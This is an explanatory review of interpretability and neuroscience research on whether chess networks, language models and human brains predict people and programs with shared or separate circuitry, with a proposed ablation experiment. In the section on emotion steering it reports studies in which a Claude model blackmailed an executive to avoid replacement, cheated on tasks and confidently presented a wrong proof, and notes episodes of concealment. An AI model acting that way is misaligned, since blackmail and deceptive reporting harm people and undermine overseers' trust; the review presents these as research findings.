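Here $m_l$ is the sum of the changes from ablating the heads in layer $l$ one at a time. Suppose only two heads matter, one in layer 2 and one in layer 6, and ablating either changes the logit by 0.6. Then $C = 4$. If the deeper head's effect doubles to 1.2 while the other stays the same, $C$ rises to 4.67. The average depth can therefore rise even if the network relies on its shallow heads as much as before.

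The table shows how many layers deeper $C$ became between ratings of 700 and 2500. The figures for forks come from the 238 to 368 positions per piece in which the fork was the network's top choice at every rating.

| Piece | Fork | Best other move | Most likely blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Bishop | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Knight | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Rook | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

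For forks, $C$ rose at each of the 18 steps between ratings. When Litman shuffled the ratings within each position 1,000 times, the shuffled data almost never produced shifts as large. Other moves also shifted deeper, including quiet moves that attack nothing, so part of the effect applies to chess moves in general. The rest depends on the move. When Litman edited the knight positions so that the same knight move attacked only the king or only the queen, the shift fell from 0.86 layers to 0.40 and 0.34, respectively.

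Individual heads account for much of the pattern. Head 8 in layer 2 contributed a roughly constant 0.5 to 0.75 logits to forks by all four pieces at every rating. It attended mainly to valuable pieces on nearby diagonals. Head 2 in layer 5 and head 12 in layer 7 became four to eight times as important for knight forks as the rating rose, and at 2500 they accounted for 30 percent of the total effect. The layer 5 head's attention followed the L-shaped pattern of knight moves. Litman tentatively suggests that the shallow head computes something basic that every fork needs, and that at higher ratings the network also uses deeper heads for more precise calculations.

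### Controls for confidence and difficulty

Maia-3 becomes more confident in strong moves at high ratings, so the deeper heads might only reflect growing confidence. To test this, Litman looked at moves that become less likely as the rating rises. The probability of the best move other than the fork fell from 13–15 percent to 6–9 percent. The most likely blunder lost more than half its probability for three of the pieces and a third for bishops. As the table shows, both kinds of move still shifted to deeper heads, so confidence in the move itself can't explain the result. A change in overall confidence might still explain it, because the whole prediction could become sharper at high ratings, which would affect unlikely moves as well as likely ones.

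Litman also ran a version of the test on Lichess puzzles, 350 of each type, and measured how much more the solution shifted than the best other move in the same position. Longer solutions did not have a larger extra shift, which suggests that difficulty did not cause it. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three, with overlapping confidence intervals. The content of the move mattered more. Checkmates by a knight against a king hemmed in by its own pieces had an extra shift of 0.30 layers, while sacrifices had almost none.

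This makes the length of the calculation an unlikely cause, but a short calculation can still be difficult, since people can easily miss a checkmate in one. Comparing puzzles by their Lichess difficulty ratings would control for difficulty more directly.

To check the ablation method, Litman decoded the network's prediction after each layer. At higher ratings, the fork's logit reached 75 percent of its final value later in the network. This agrees with the ablations, though both measures use the logit of a single move. Adding the same amount to every move's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a head that only did this would look important without affecting any prediction. Comparing the fork's logit with another move's would remove this problem. Litman also ablated only one head at a time, so backup heads could have hidden some contributions.

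### Knowledge that a simulated beginner doesn't use

The shallow head's constant contribution suggests that Maia-3 uses some of the same chess knowledge at every rating. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether Maia-2 represents less about a position when it imitates a beginner, or represents the same things and uses them differently. To test this, they collected over a million positions in which the network predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ratings.

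Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's activations, were right about 96 percent of the time across 172 facts about a position, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. For a typical fact, their accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points across ratings.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's final layer to choose the best move, training a separate version for each of 71 of these facts. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. Final layers trained only on activations at the highest rating did almost as well, at 80.0 percent. So when Maia-2 predicts a beginner's blunder, its activations usually still contain enough information to find the best move.

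Retraining shows that the information is available, but not that the original network would use it. A second experiment is more informative about whether it would. The researchers amplified internal features associated with the relevant facts without changing any weights. The share of best moves rose to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent when they amplified random features.

This looks like a shared core of chess knowledge, with the rating controlling how that knowledge affects the move. But all 172 facts concern the current board, and none requires looking ahead. Tang and colleagues also probed Maia-2 for its overall evaluation of a position, which did vary with the rating. The core may therefore contain threats and defences but not judgements about who is winning.

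### Why skill is a poor substitute for kind of agent

All 19 ratings in Litman's experiment represent people, because Maia-3 learned only from human games. The heads that matter more at high ratings therefore can't be assumed to be engine-specific, and the constant head can't be assumed to be generic agent circuitry. A head that contributes equally at every rating might help predict any chess player, or it might help predict only people, for example by tracking where human attention tends to fall.

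Setting the rating input very high doesn't solve this. Monroe and colleagues describe a rating of 5000 as engine-level, but the best human players are rated about 3000. A setting of 5000 therefore extrapolates the trend among people to a strength that no one in the training data had. A real engine of that strength might play quite differently from this extrapolation, just as Stockfish and Leela play differently from each other.

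The weak end has the same problem, because weakened versions of Stockfish don't play like weak people. Litman's result still shows that the input can change which components matter, even when the weights are fixed. A network that predicts both people and engines could similarly use some heads for both and others for only one. An experimenter would therefore have to test each ablation on every kind of player, because a head that does little for one kind could matter a lot for another.

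### Look-ahead in an engine's network

The other network in the comparison, Leela's, learned to predict which moves a search program explores most, so in effect it predicts an artificial agent. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied it without the search program to find out whether the network itself looks ahead to future moves.

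They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed board into the run on the original board. Leela has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could patch one square at a time.

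The square where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply mattered far more than expected. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the square that differed between the boards and the square of the immediate move, had an average effect of only 0.55.

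Jenner and colleagues traced some of this effect to head 12 in layer 12, which carries information from the square of the future move to the square of the immediate one. They zeroed the single attention weight connecting the two squares. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 attention weights together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also read the future move's landing square from the activations with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent in an untrained network. The study covered only difficult puzzles and one line of play in each, so it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

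In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. Which heads mattered depended on the type of position. The layer 12 head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went to a different square. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head mattered much. If an experimenter's human games had one of these patterns and the engine games had the other, the layer 12 head could look human-specific or engine-specific only because the positions differed.

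Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of Leela's 360 attention heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, much like the knight-move head that Litman found in Maia-3. This similarity is only weak evidence of generic agent circuitry, because even a network that just lists legal moves must compute how a knight moves.

Engine networks can also compute the right move and then not output it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded Leela's top move after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but later layers favoured safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to reduce this bias, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

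The pattern is similar to the one in Maia-2, where information about the right move is available but doesn't determine the prediction. Leela learned from games it played against itself, so its failure can't come from imitating people. An experimenter who finds late components that override a good move should therefore not assume that those components represent human error.

### Engine networks adapted to predict people

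Two recent designs connect human and engine prediction directly. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) froze the weights of a trained Leela network and added a branch that reads a written description of the game, including details such as the player's rating, and adjusts the activations at every layer. The branch starts with no effect, so before training the combined network makes the same predictions as Leela. Siu and Istead trained only the added parts, using human games, and the result was competitive with specialised networks at predicting human moves.

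An engine's internal calculations therefore seem to be a good basis for predicting people. UniMaia also resembles the calibration network proposed earlier, which adds human-only parts to a frozen engine core. An experimenter could use UniMaia for an easy first test by finding the look-ahead heads in the frozen core, ablating them with the human branch switched on, and measuring the damage to human prediction. Switching the branch off restores the original Leela, so the experimenter could then repeat the ablation and measure the damage to engine prediction. Similar damage in both cases would suggest that the network uses the same heads to predict both kinds of player.

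*Matilda* (2026) reverses the arrangement by starting from Maia-3's predictions of human moves and modeling strong play as a departure from them. Researchers can therefore use either an engine or a model of human play as the core and add the other to it. Neither design shows which structure a network would develop if it learned to predict both human and engine moves from the start, because the designers chose how to separate the two.

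### A proposal for the complete test in chess

Litman ablated a network that predicts people, and Jenner and colleagues ablated one that predicts an engine. The missing experiment needs a single network that does both. This is a proposal for how to run it:

1. Take positions from human games and from engine games, with one position per game. Record what people and programs play in each of them. This means recruiting people to choose moves in the engine positions.
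2. Use six kinds of player: people rated about 1100, people rated about 1900, Leela, Stockfish, a version of Stockfish with enough noise to be as unpredictable as a person, and a human-like program that samples its moves from Maia-3.
3. Train one network from a random start on equal numbers of moves by people and programs. Give each kind of player an arbitrary identity tag, such as a number, so that nothing in the input marks a player as human.
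4. Train the same network to list the legal moves, as Maia-2 does. This provides a task that involves no agent.
5. Choose components on half of the positions and ablate them on the other half, at several doses and alongside matched random components. Measure loss and log odds for every kind of player.
6. Repeat the experiment on several networks trained from different random starts.

The network should receive only the current position as input. When an engine chooses a move in a position from a human game, the earlier moves were played by people, so they would reveal more about the person than about the engine. Hiding them removes this advantage in predicting the person's moves, but it also prevents the test from finding human-specific circuitry that uses earlier moves.

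Each of the four architectures predicts a different set of results. The table also includes a variant of the shared circuit that stores a setting for how rational the player is. In the table, "worse" means that the ablation clearly raises the loss. The entries in the column for programs with human errors apply if Maia-3 copies those errors well.

| Architecture and ablation | People | Human-like program | Noisy Stockfish | Leela and ordinary Stockfish | Legal moves |
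|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared circuit: remove part of it | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse | Same |
| Shared circuit with a rationality setting: fix it at the engine level | Worse | Worse | Worse | Same | Same |
| Shared core and human addition: remove the core | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse | Same |
| Shared core and human addition: remove the addition | Worse | Worse | Same | Same | Same |
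| Shared core and an addition for each: remove the engine addition | Same | Same | Worse | Worse | Same |
| Two separate circuits: remove the human circuit | Worse | Worse | Same | Same | Same |
| Two separate circuits: remove the engine circuit | Same | Same | Worse | Worse | Same |

An experimenter can't identify the architecture from any single row. For example, removing a human-specific addition to a shared core produces the same pattern as removing a complete human circuit, so the experimenter also has to search for a shared core. If a thorough search finds none, two separate circuits become more likely.

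No row in the table shows damage only to the network's imitation of people. If an ablation produced that result, the experimenter would first have to check that the human-like program isn't a poor copy of human behavior.

The experiment needs enough positions to show that an ablation leaves engine prediction intact. Suppose the change in loss after an ablation has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across positions. With 100 positions, the standard error of the average change is 0.05 nats, so the experimenter couldn't distinguish a rise of 0.02 nats from no rise. With 10,000 positions, the standard error is 0.005 nats, and a rise of 0.02 would be clear. The experimenter should also decide beforehand how small the rise in loss for engines must be to count as "same", for example less than a tenth of the rise for people.

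Repeating the test in Go would help show whether the result is specific to chess. KataGo's *Extra Networks* includes a network that predicts the moves of human Go players of different ranks and historical periods. That network could serve as the human-like program, with KataGo's ordinary networks among the engines.

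## Evidence from activity alone in brains and language models

Since at least 2002, neuroscientists have scanned people's brains while they play a simple game against a person or a computer. These studies compare human and artificial opponents more directly than any ablation study so far, but nearly all of them only record brain activity.

The scans use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Extra activity when the player faces a human opponent shows that the brain processes the two opponents differently. But a scan, like a localizer, can't show which regions the player needs in order to predict either opponent.

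Shared activity is ambiguous too, because each point in a scan averages over many neurons. Discussing how the brain mirrors other people's actions, Frith and Singer (2008) point out in *The role of social cognition in decision making* that a region can respond in two conditions because it contains two intermingled populations of neurons. A region that responds to both people and programs could therefore contain two separate circuits. Conversely, a region that responds more to people could contain one shared circuit that is more active for people.

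### A human opponent or an intentional one

A set of brain regions called the mentalizing network becomes more active when people think about what others believe, want or intend. Its main parts are the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) on each side of the brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet; the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead; and the precuneus, further back.

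In 2002, Helen Gallagher and colleagues scanned people playing rock-paper-scissors. The players believed they were sometimes facing a person and sometimes a computer that followed simple rules based on their last move. In both cases the moves were random. The anterior paracingulate cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, was the only region more active against the person. According to Frith and Singer, players described the human opponent as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the computer as following a design. They also felt more time pressure against the computer, so the extra activity wasn't simply due to the person seeming harder to beat.

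However, the human opponent was also trying to win, while the non-human opponent was following rules. The extra activity could have come from either difference.

A 2012 experiment by Thierry Chaminade and colleagues removed part of the confound by adding a robot that players believed had artificial intelligence. The medial prefrontal cortex and both TPJs were more active when players faced a person than when they faced a computer that moved at random. Only the TPJ still differed between the person and the robot, and the researchers concluded that it was specifically involved in mentalizing about humans. But the human opponent was always trying to win, so the experiment didn't test how the brain responds to a person who isn't.

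### Crossing the two factors

Abu-Akel and colleagues separated the two factors by telling 24 participants that they would play rock-paper-scissors against four opponents:

| | Chooses freely | Follows a script |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A professional player | A person with a predetermined list of moves |
| Computer | A program that analyses the participant's strategy | A program with a predetermined list of moves |

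A computer program actually chose every move at random. It failed to respond in 3 percent of the rounds against the supposedly human opponents, to make them more convincing. Each participant played 50 rounds against each opponent, and none expressed doubt about who the opponents were. Participants won about equally often against all four, so neither the opponents' moves nor the results can explain differences in brain activity.

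| Comparison | Regions with more activity |
|---|---|
| Free over scripted | Both TPJs, anterior paracingulate cortex, precuneus, right temporal pole, middle temporal gyri |
| Scripted over free | Superior parietal lobule |
| Human over computer | Right TPJ, anterior paracingulate cortex |
| Computer over human | Both frontal poles |
| Free computer and scripted human over the other two | Left frontal pole |

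Opponents that seemed to choose freely activated most of the mentalizing network, whether or not they were human. Human opponents produced extra activity in only two parts of it, and both also responded to free choice. Abu-Akel and colleagues suggest that the presence of a person prompts people to think about mental states, even when that person is reading from a list and there is no strategy to work out. If they are right, people use the same machinery for humans and computers, but use it more readily for humans.

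That would favour generic agent circuitry, but the evidence is weak in two ways. The comparison of free and scripted opponents averages over humans and computers. If free choice raised activity by 2 units for humans and by 0 for computers, the average would still rise by 1. An interaction test should detect this difference, and there was no significant interaction in the mentalizing network, but a test with 24 participants could have missed a moderate one. The "smaller part" of the network is also uncertain, because a region can narrowly pass the statistical threshold in one comparison and narrowly fail it in the other.

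The left frontal pole responded most to the two unusual opponents, the computer that thinks and the person who doesn't. Abu-Akel and colleagues propose that it helps people override their usual assumptions about people and computers. A network could have a similar component that responds to unusual agents like these, and an experimenter who tested only ordinary people and programs wouldn't see its effect.

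Because the moves were random, the experiment tested only what participants believed about their opponents. Like Kim's guessing games, it therefore bears on the label sense of "human-specific".

### Robots that look human and robots that act sociably

Other studies treat being human as a matter of degree. In *Can Machines Think?*, Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008) introduced 20 men to four partners: a computer, a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons, a child-sized robot with a moving face, and a person. The men played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a brain scanner, choosing to cooperate or defect on each turn. All four partners in fact responded at random.

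Krach and colleagues found that activity in the right TPJ and the medial frontal cortex rose from the computer to the Lego arms, the humanlike robot and the person. The men defected about 60 percent of the time against every partner, so the rise didn't come from playing differently. They also rated the more humanlike partners as more intelligent and more fun. Because Krach and colleagues did not vary intentionality separately, they could not tell whether activity rose with human-likeness or with perceived intelligence.

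This alternative is plausible because the brain seems to track how sophisticated an opponent is. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, a 2026 fMRI study of strategic games, identified a network of regions whose activity follows players' changing beliefs about their opponents' sophistication. A generic setting for sophistication would respond differently to people and simple computers without being specific to either.

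Even the computer partner raised activity in the right TPJ compared with a control task in which the men pressed two buttons alternately. This doesn't show that the men thought about the computer's mind. *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, a 2026 study of rock-paper-scissors, suggests that simply playing a game may explain part of the difference between a game and a control task.

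*Beyond human-likeness* (Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to 42 men playing rock-paper-scissors with a woman, a humanoid robot with arms and a head, a robot with expressive eyes and a forklift, and a computer. The forklift robot looked less human than the humanoid but behaved more expressively, pouting and slamming its forklift on the table when it lost. The men rated it as more fun and more competitive than the humanoid.

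The researchers had predicted that activity would rise with human-likeness, and it did in both TPJs and some other regions. In an exploratory analysis they swapped the two robots, so that the order followed sociability, and the trend became somewhat stronger. The standard formula for a linear trend over four conditions helps to show how much this means:

$$T = -3c - f + u + 3h,$$

where $c$, $f$, $u$ and $h$ are the activity for the computer, the forklift robot, the humanoid and the human. Swapping the robots changes $T$ by $2(f-u)$, so the improvement depends entirely on the forklift robot producing more activity than the humanoid. It did on average, but the difference was often too small to be statistically significant.

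A linear trend is also weak evidence of a gradual rise. $T$ is 3.33 if activity climbs in equal steps from 0 to 1, and it is still 3 if activity is 0 for all three machines and 1 for the human. The direct comparisons by Jastrzab and colleagues look more like the second case. The human differed from the machines in several regions, but neither robot differed significantly from the computer in the mentalizing regions during play.

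The comparison between the human and the two robots is the most useful, because the researchers told participants that all three were trying to win and that only the computer played at random. Both TPJs were more active for the human than for either robot, which supports an extra response to people. But in the same analysis, the right TPJ did not differ significantly between the human and the random computer, which should have been the easiest difference to detect. Participants also rated all four partners as equally strategic, so they may not have believed what they were told.

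Activity in the mentalizing regions stayed close to or slightly below its resting level. Jastrzab and colleagues suggest that people may think about others as much at rest as while playing. An ablation test avoids this problem because it compares the ablated network with the intact one on the same task.

### Opponents that really learn

The moves in all these experiments were random, so the player had nothing to predict. *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction* (Ogawa and Kameda, 2019) used opponents that actually differed. Thirty students played a game in which they won if they chose the same symbol as their opponent. Matching on a star paid 60 yen and matching on a diamond paid 20 yen.

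The first opponent was another student. The second was a program that chose the star a quarter of the time. Against it, the star was worth an average of $60 \times 0.25 = 15$ yen and the diamond $20 \times 0.75 = 15$, so the player could not gain by favouring either. The third was a program that used the last six rounds to predict the player's choices. The researchers told the players which opponent they faced and described how each program worked.

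Players played similarly against the student and the learning program. How often they chose the high-paying symbol against the student had a correlation of 0.60 with how often they chose it against the learning program, and 0.20 with how often they chose it against the fixed program. Their left TPJ activity patterns were also more similar when they faced the student and the learning program, but their right TPJ was more active against the student than against either program.

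These results suggest that the left TPJ runs a process shared across responsive opponents and that the right TPJ adds one specific to humans. Ogawa and Kameda call this a double dissociation, but it is based only on activity, so it doesn't show what would happen if either region stopped working. The right TPJ's activity had no significant relation to players' choices against any opponent, so the region may register that the opponent is human without contributing to the prediction. The evidence for the left TPJ is weak because the similarity result only just reached significance ($p = 0.042$), and a classifier could not distinguish the opponents using activity in either region.

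The right TPJ result also conflicts with that of Abu-Akel and colleagues, who found that the region responded to freely choosing opponents of both kinds. The conflict may arise because both of Ogawa and Kameda's programs engaged the right TPJ equally. They described the fixed program as following an "economically rational strategy", and under Dennett's intentional stance, such a program is as much a rational agent as one that learns.

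The studies agree fairly well that the brain responds somewhat differently to people, but they agree less on which regions do so. In *Distinct Neurocognitive Strategies for Comprehensions of Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ge and Han (2008) had people infer how a person or a computer had reasoned. Precuneus activity rose only for human reasoning, whereas Abu-Akel and colleagues found that the precuneus responded to free choice but not specifically to humans.

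Researchers can also interfere with a brain region temporarily, which comes closer to ablation. *The right temporoparietal junction and cooperation dilemma* (Tei and Fujino, 2021) notes that although many scans link the right TPJ to dilemmas about cooperation, few experiments have tested whether it plays a causal role. Blair-West, Hoy and colleagues (2018), in *No Change in Social Decision-Making Following Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, tested this by passing a weak current through the scalp over the right TPJ of 34 volunteers, who then played a bargaining game. Their decisions were no different after real stimulation than after sham stimulation. The current may have been too weak or too diffuse to matter, so the region could still be necessary, but the result shows that activity in a scan doesn't guarantee that stimulating the region will change behaviour.

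### The crossed design in a neural network

The design that Abu-Akel and colleagues used would transfer well to ablation. In this invented example, an experimenter ablates three components and records the rise in loss, in nats, for four kinds of player:

| What the component does | Free human | Scripted human | Free program | Scripted program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts anything that pursues a goal | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
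| Uses the information that the player is human | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Predicts only people who pursue a goal | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The early brain studies compared only the first kind of player with the last. That comparison gives a difference of 0.30 for all three components, so it can't tell them apart. The crossed design can. The first component has an effect of free choice alone, the second has an effect of being human alone, and the third has an interaction:

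$$(0.30 - 0.00) - (0.00 - 0.00) = 0.30.$$

The six kinds of player in the chess proposal all try to win, so the proposal covers only the "free" half of this table. Adding a person and a program that both follow a simple rule, such as playing the first legal move in alphabetical order, would supply the other half. The two would make identical moves in any position, so if an ablation affected them differently, the cause would have to be the identity tag.

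In the brain studies, random moves kept the opponents' behaviour equal, but the players in a network experiment have to be predictable to some degree. Random moves would leave the network nothing to predict, so removing a component that encodes a great deal about people might not harm its performance.

### Speakers' emotions in Claude

Researchers have recorded how language models represent people and artificial characters. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They first had it write stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result is a direction in activation space that represents that emotion, such as "desperate".

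They then had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with an emotion chosen separately for each. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. This let them find four directions for every emotion:

| | Measured while the human speaks | Measured while the assistant speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

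They compared directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The two present-speaker directions were highly similar, and so were the two other-speaker directions, but a present-speaker direction and an other-speaker direction were nearly at right angles. The model therefore distinguished the speaker from the listener, not the human from the assistant. The researchers saw no significant directions specific to either character, and the pattern was the same when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names.

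The similarity is the more informative part of this result, because unrelated directions in a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016. High similarity between the directions for the human's emotion and the assistant's is much less likely to arise by chance, and suggests that the model represents both in the same way.

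There are two reasons not to treat this as evidence of generic agent circuitry. The first is that the researchers gave the assistant in these dialogues human emotions. It is labelled artificial but behaves like a person, as do the triangles and circles with human motives in the tests that Tsvilodub and colleagues used, so the dialogues never required the model to predict an agent that works differently from a person.

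The other reason is that subtracting an average can hide a difference between humans and AI systems. Suppose a model has only two activations, the first of which registers the kind of speaker and the second the emotion:

| Speaker | Happy | Sad | Average | Happy minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | (5, 2) | (5, 0) | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| AI | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The two "happy" directions are identical (cosine of 1), even though the first activation perfectly separates humans from AI systems. If Sofroniew and colleagues built the dialogue directions the same way as the story directions, their comparison could detect a human-specific way of representing emotion but would miss a component that encodes only whether the speaker is human.

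### Steering is separate evidence

In the same paper, Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model by adding a direction to its activations while it ran. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learns that it will be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail 22 percent of the time. Adding the "desperate" direction made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" direction made it much less common. In another test, the model chose between pairs of activities, and steering with the "blissful" direction on an activity made the model more likely to prefer it.

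These results show that the emotion directions can affect the assistant's own behaviour. The researchers did not test whether steering along the same direction changes the model's predictions of both a human and an artificial agent. The steering results, even combined with the speaker geometry, therefore don't show that the model predicts people and programs with the same parts.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) disputes what the directions represent. The model may instead track features of a situation, such as how few options remain or how likely someone is to be watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction built from stories about desperate characters would partly represent "an agent running out of options". Steering would still work whenever the emotion and the situation occur together.

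Peiris cites as evidence the finding that adding the "desperate" direction made the model cheat more on tasks without sounding desperate. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, but the model then sounded agitated. Peiris also cites Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which attempted an impossible proof. Activity along the "hopeful" and "satisfied" directions rose as the model confidently presented a wrong answer. On the situational account, the model was in the position of an agent finishing its work, whether or not the work was right.

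The argument from tone is not very strong, since a desperate person can also cheat calmly. The wrong proof also fits an emotional account if the model mistook it for a success. Peiris presents the two accounts as hypotheses and proposes testing them by measuring the emotion directions in episodes where the model concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had reported only other kinds of features for those episodes.

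This criticism doesn't affect the speaker geometry, because the model could organise situations by present and other speaker just as well as it could emotions. It would even make a generic reading somewhat more natural, because a chess engine can run out of good options even though it can't easily be desperate.

### Features that do separate speakers

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, reached a different conclusion about speakers in Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model from Google. The model answered as its usual assistant, played one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog) or wrote a story. The researchers split its activations into features, directions that often match a recognisable concept, and looked for ones that distinguished these settings.

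Researchers found features tied to the assistant, such as one that leads the model to reassure the user. Many of these features were also present when the model role-played four characters, but they were mostly absent for characters in stories. Steering supported the features' link to the assistant. For example, amplifying some of them made a role-played character describe itself as an AI.

The two studies disagree partly because their methods favor opposite findings. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion directions after a subtraction that can remove constant differences between speakers, so they could have overlooked speaker-specific features. Danilov and colleagues discarded features that were about equally active in every setting. This would have removed any feature that served every speaker equally, so they could not have found a shared core. They also discarded features that were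 rarely active or depended on exact wording. At the middle of the three layers they studied, these filters and a check on steering effects reduced 31,357 features to 225.

Neither study directly tests for human-specific circuitry, either. The assistant features affect which character the model speaks as. A model playing a robot still produces the words itself, and it may use different features to do so than it would use to predict a robot's next move.

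### Steering beliefs about an opponent

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) focuses more on prediction. Three language models with 20 to 70 billion parameters played repeated games against an opponent that chose between actions A and B with fixed probabilities. The models' input included the history of the game but not the probabilities. The researchers trained linear probes to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the model's activations just before it moved.

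The probes were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked about the opponent. On this task, though, a similar predictor given only the list of past moves did nearly as well. The probe may therefore have found little more than a running count of how often the opponent had played A.

Sobotka and colleagues then used the probe's weights to steer the model towards believing that the opponent had a different strategy. They compared the steered model's choices with the choices it made when the opponent really had that strategy, using the total variation distance:

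$$d(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

Suppose the model plays A 40 percent of the time without steering and 70 percent of the time against the target opponent. The distance is 0.30. If steering raises the rate of A to 55 percent, the distance falls to 0.15.

In these games, steering moved the model closer to the target in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. The causal effect is real but limited, and the measure counts a move from 40 to 41 percent as a success just as it does a move from 40 to 55. In a card game and a game of hidden identities, some or all of the effects were near chance. The models also didn't make full use of what they represented. In about 95 percent of the repeated games, choosing the best reply to the probe's reading of the opponent would have earned more than the model's own play. A probe can therefore find accurate information about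 an opponent that hardly affects what the model does.

The prompt for the repeated games calls the opponent only "Player 1", so the result doesn't distinguish beliefs about people from beliefs about programs. An experimenter could easily describe Player 1 as a person in half of the games and as a program in the other half, keep the moves the same, and train a probe on only the "person" games. If steering with that probe changed the model's play just as much in the "program" games, the model would probably be using one representation for both. If steering worked only in the "person" games, the representation would depend at least on the label.

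To test whether the model normally depends on that direction, the experimenter would also have to ablate it, ask the model to predict Player 1's next move, and compare how much its predictions worsen for the "person" and the "program". An identity swap could then locate where the label enters. Finally, the experimenter would cross the labels with behaviour, using real people's choices in some games and a learning program's in others.
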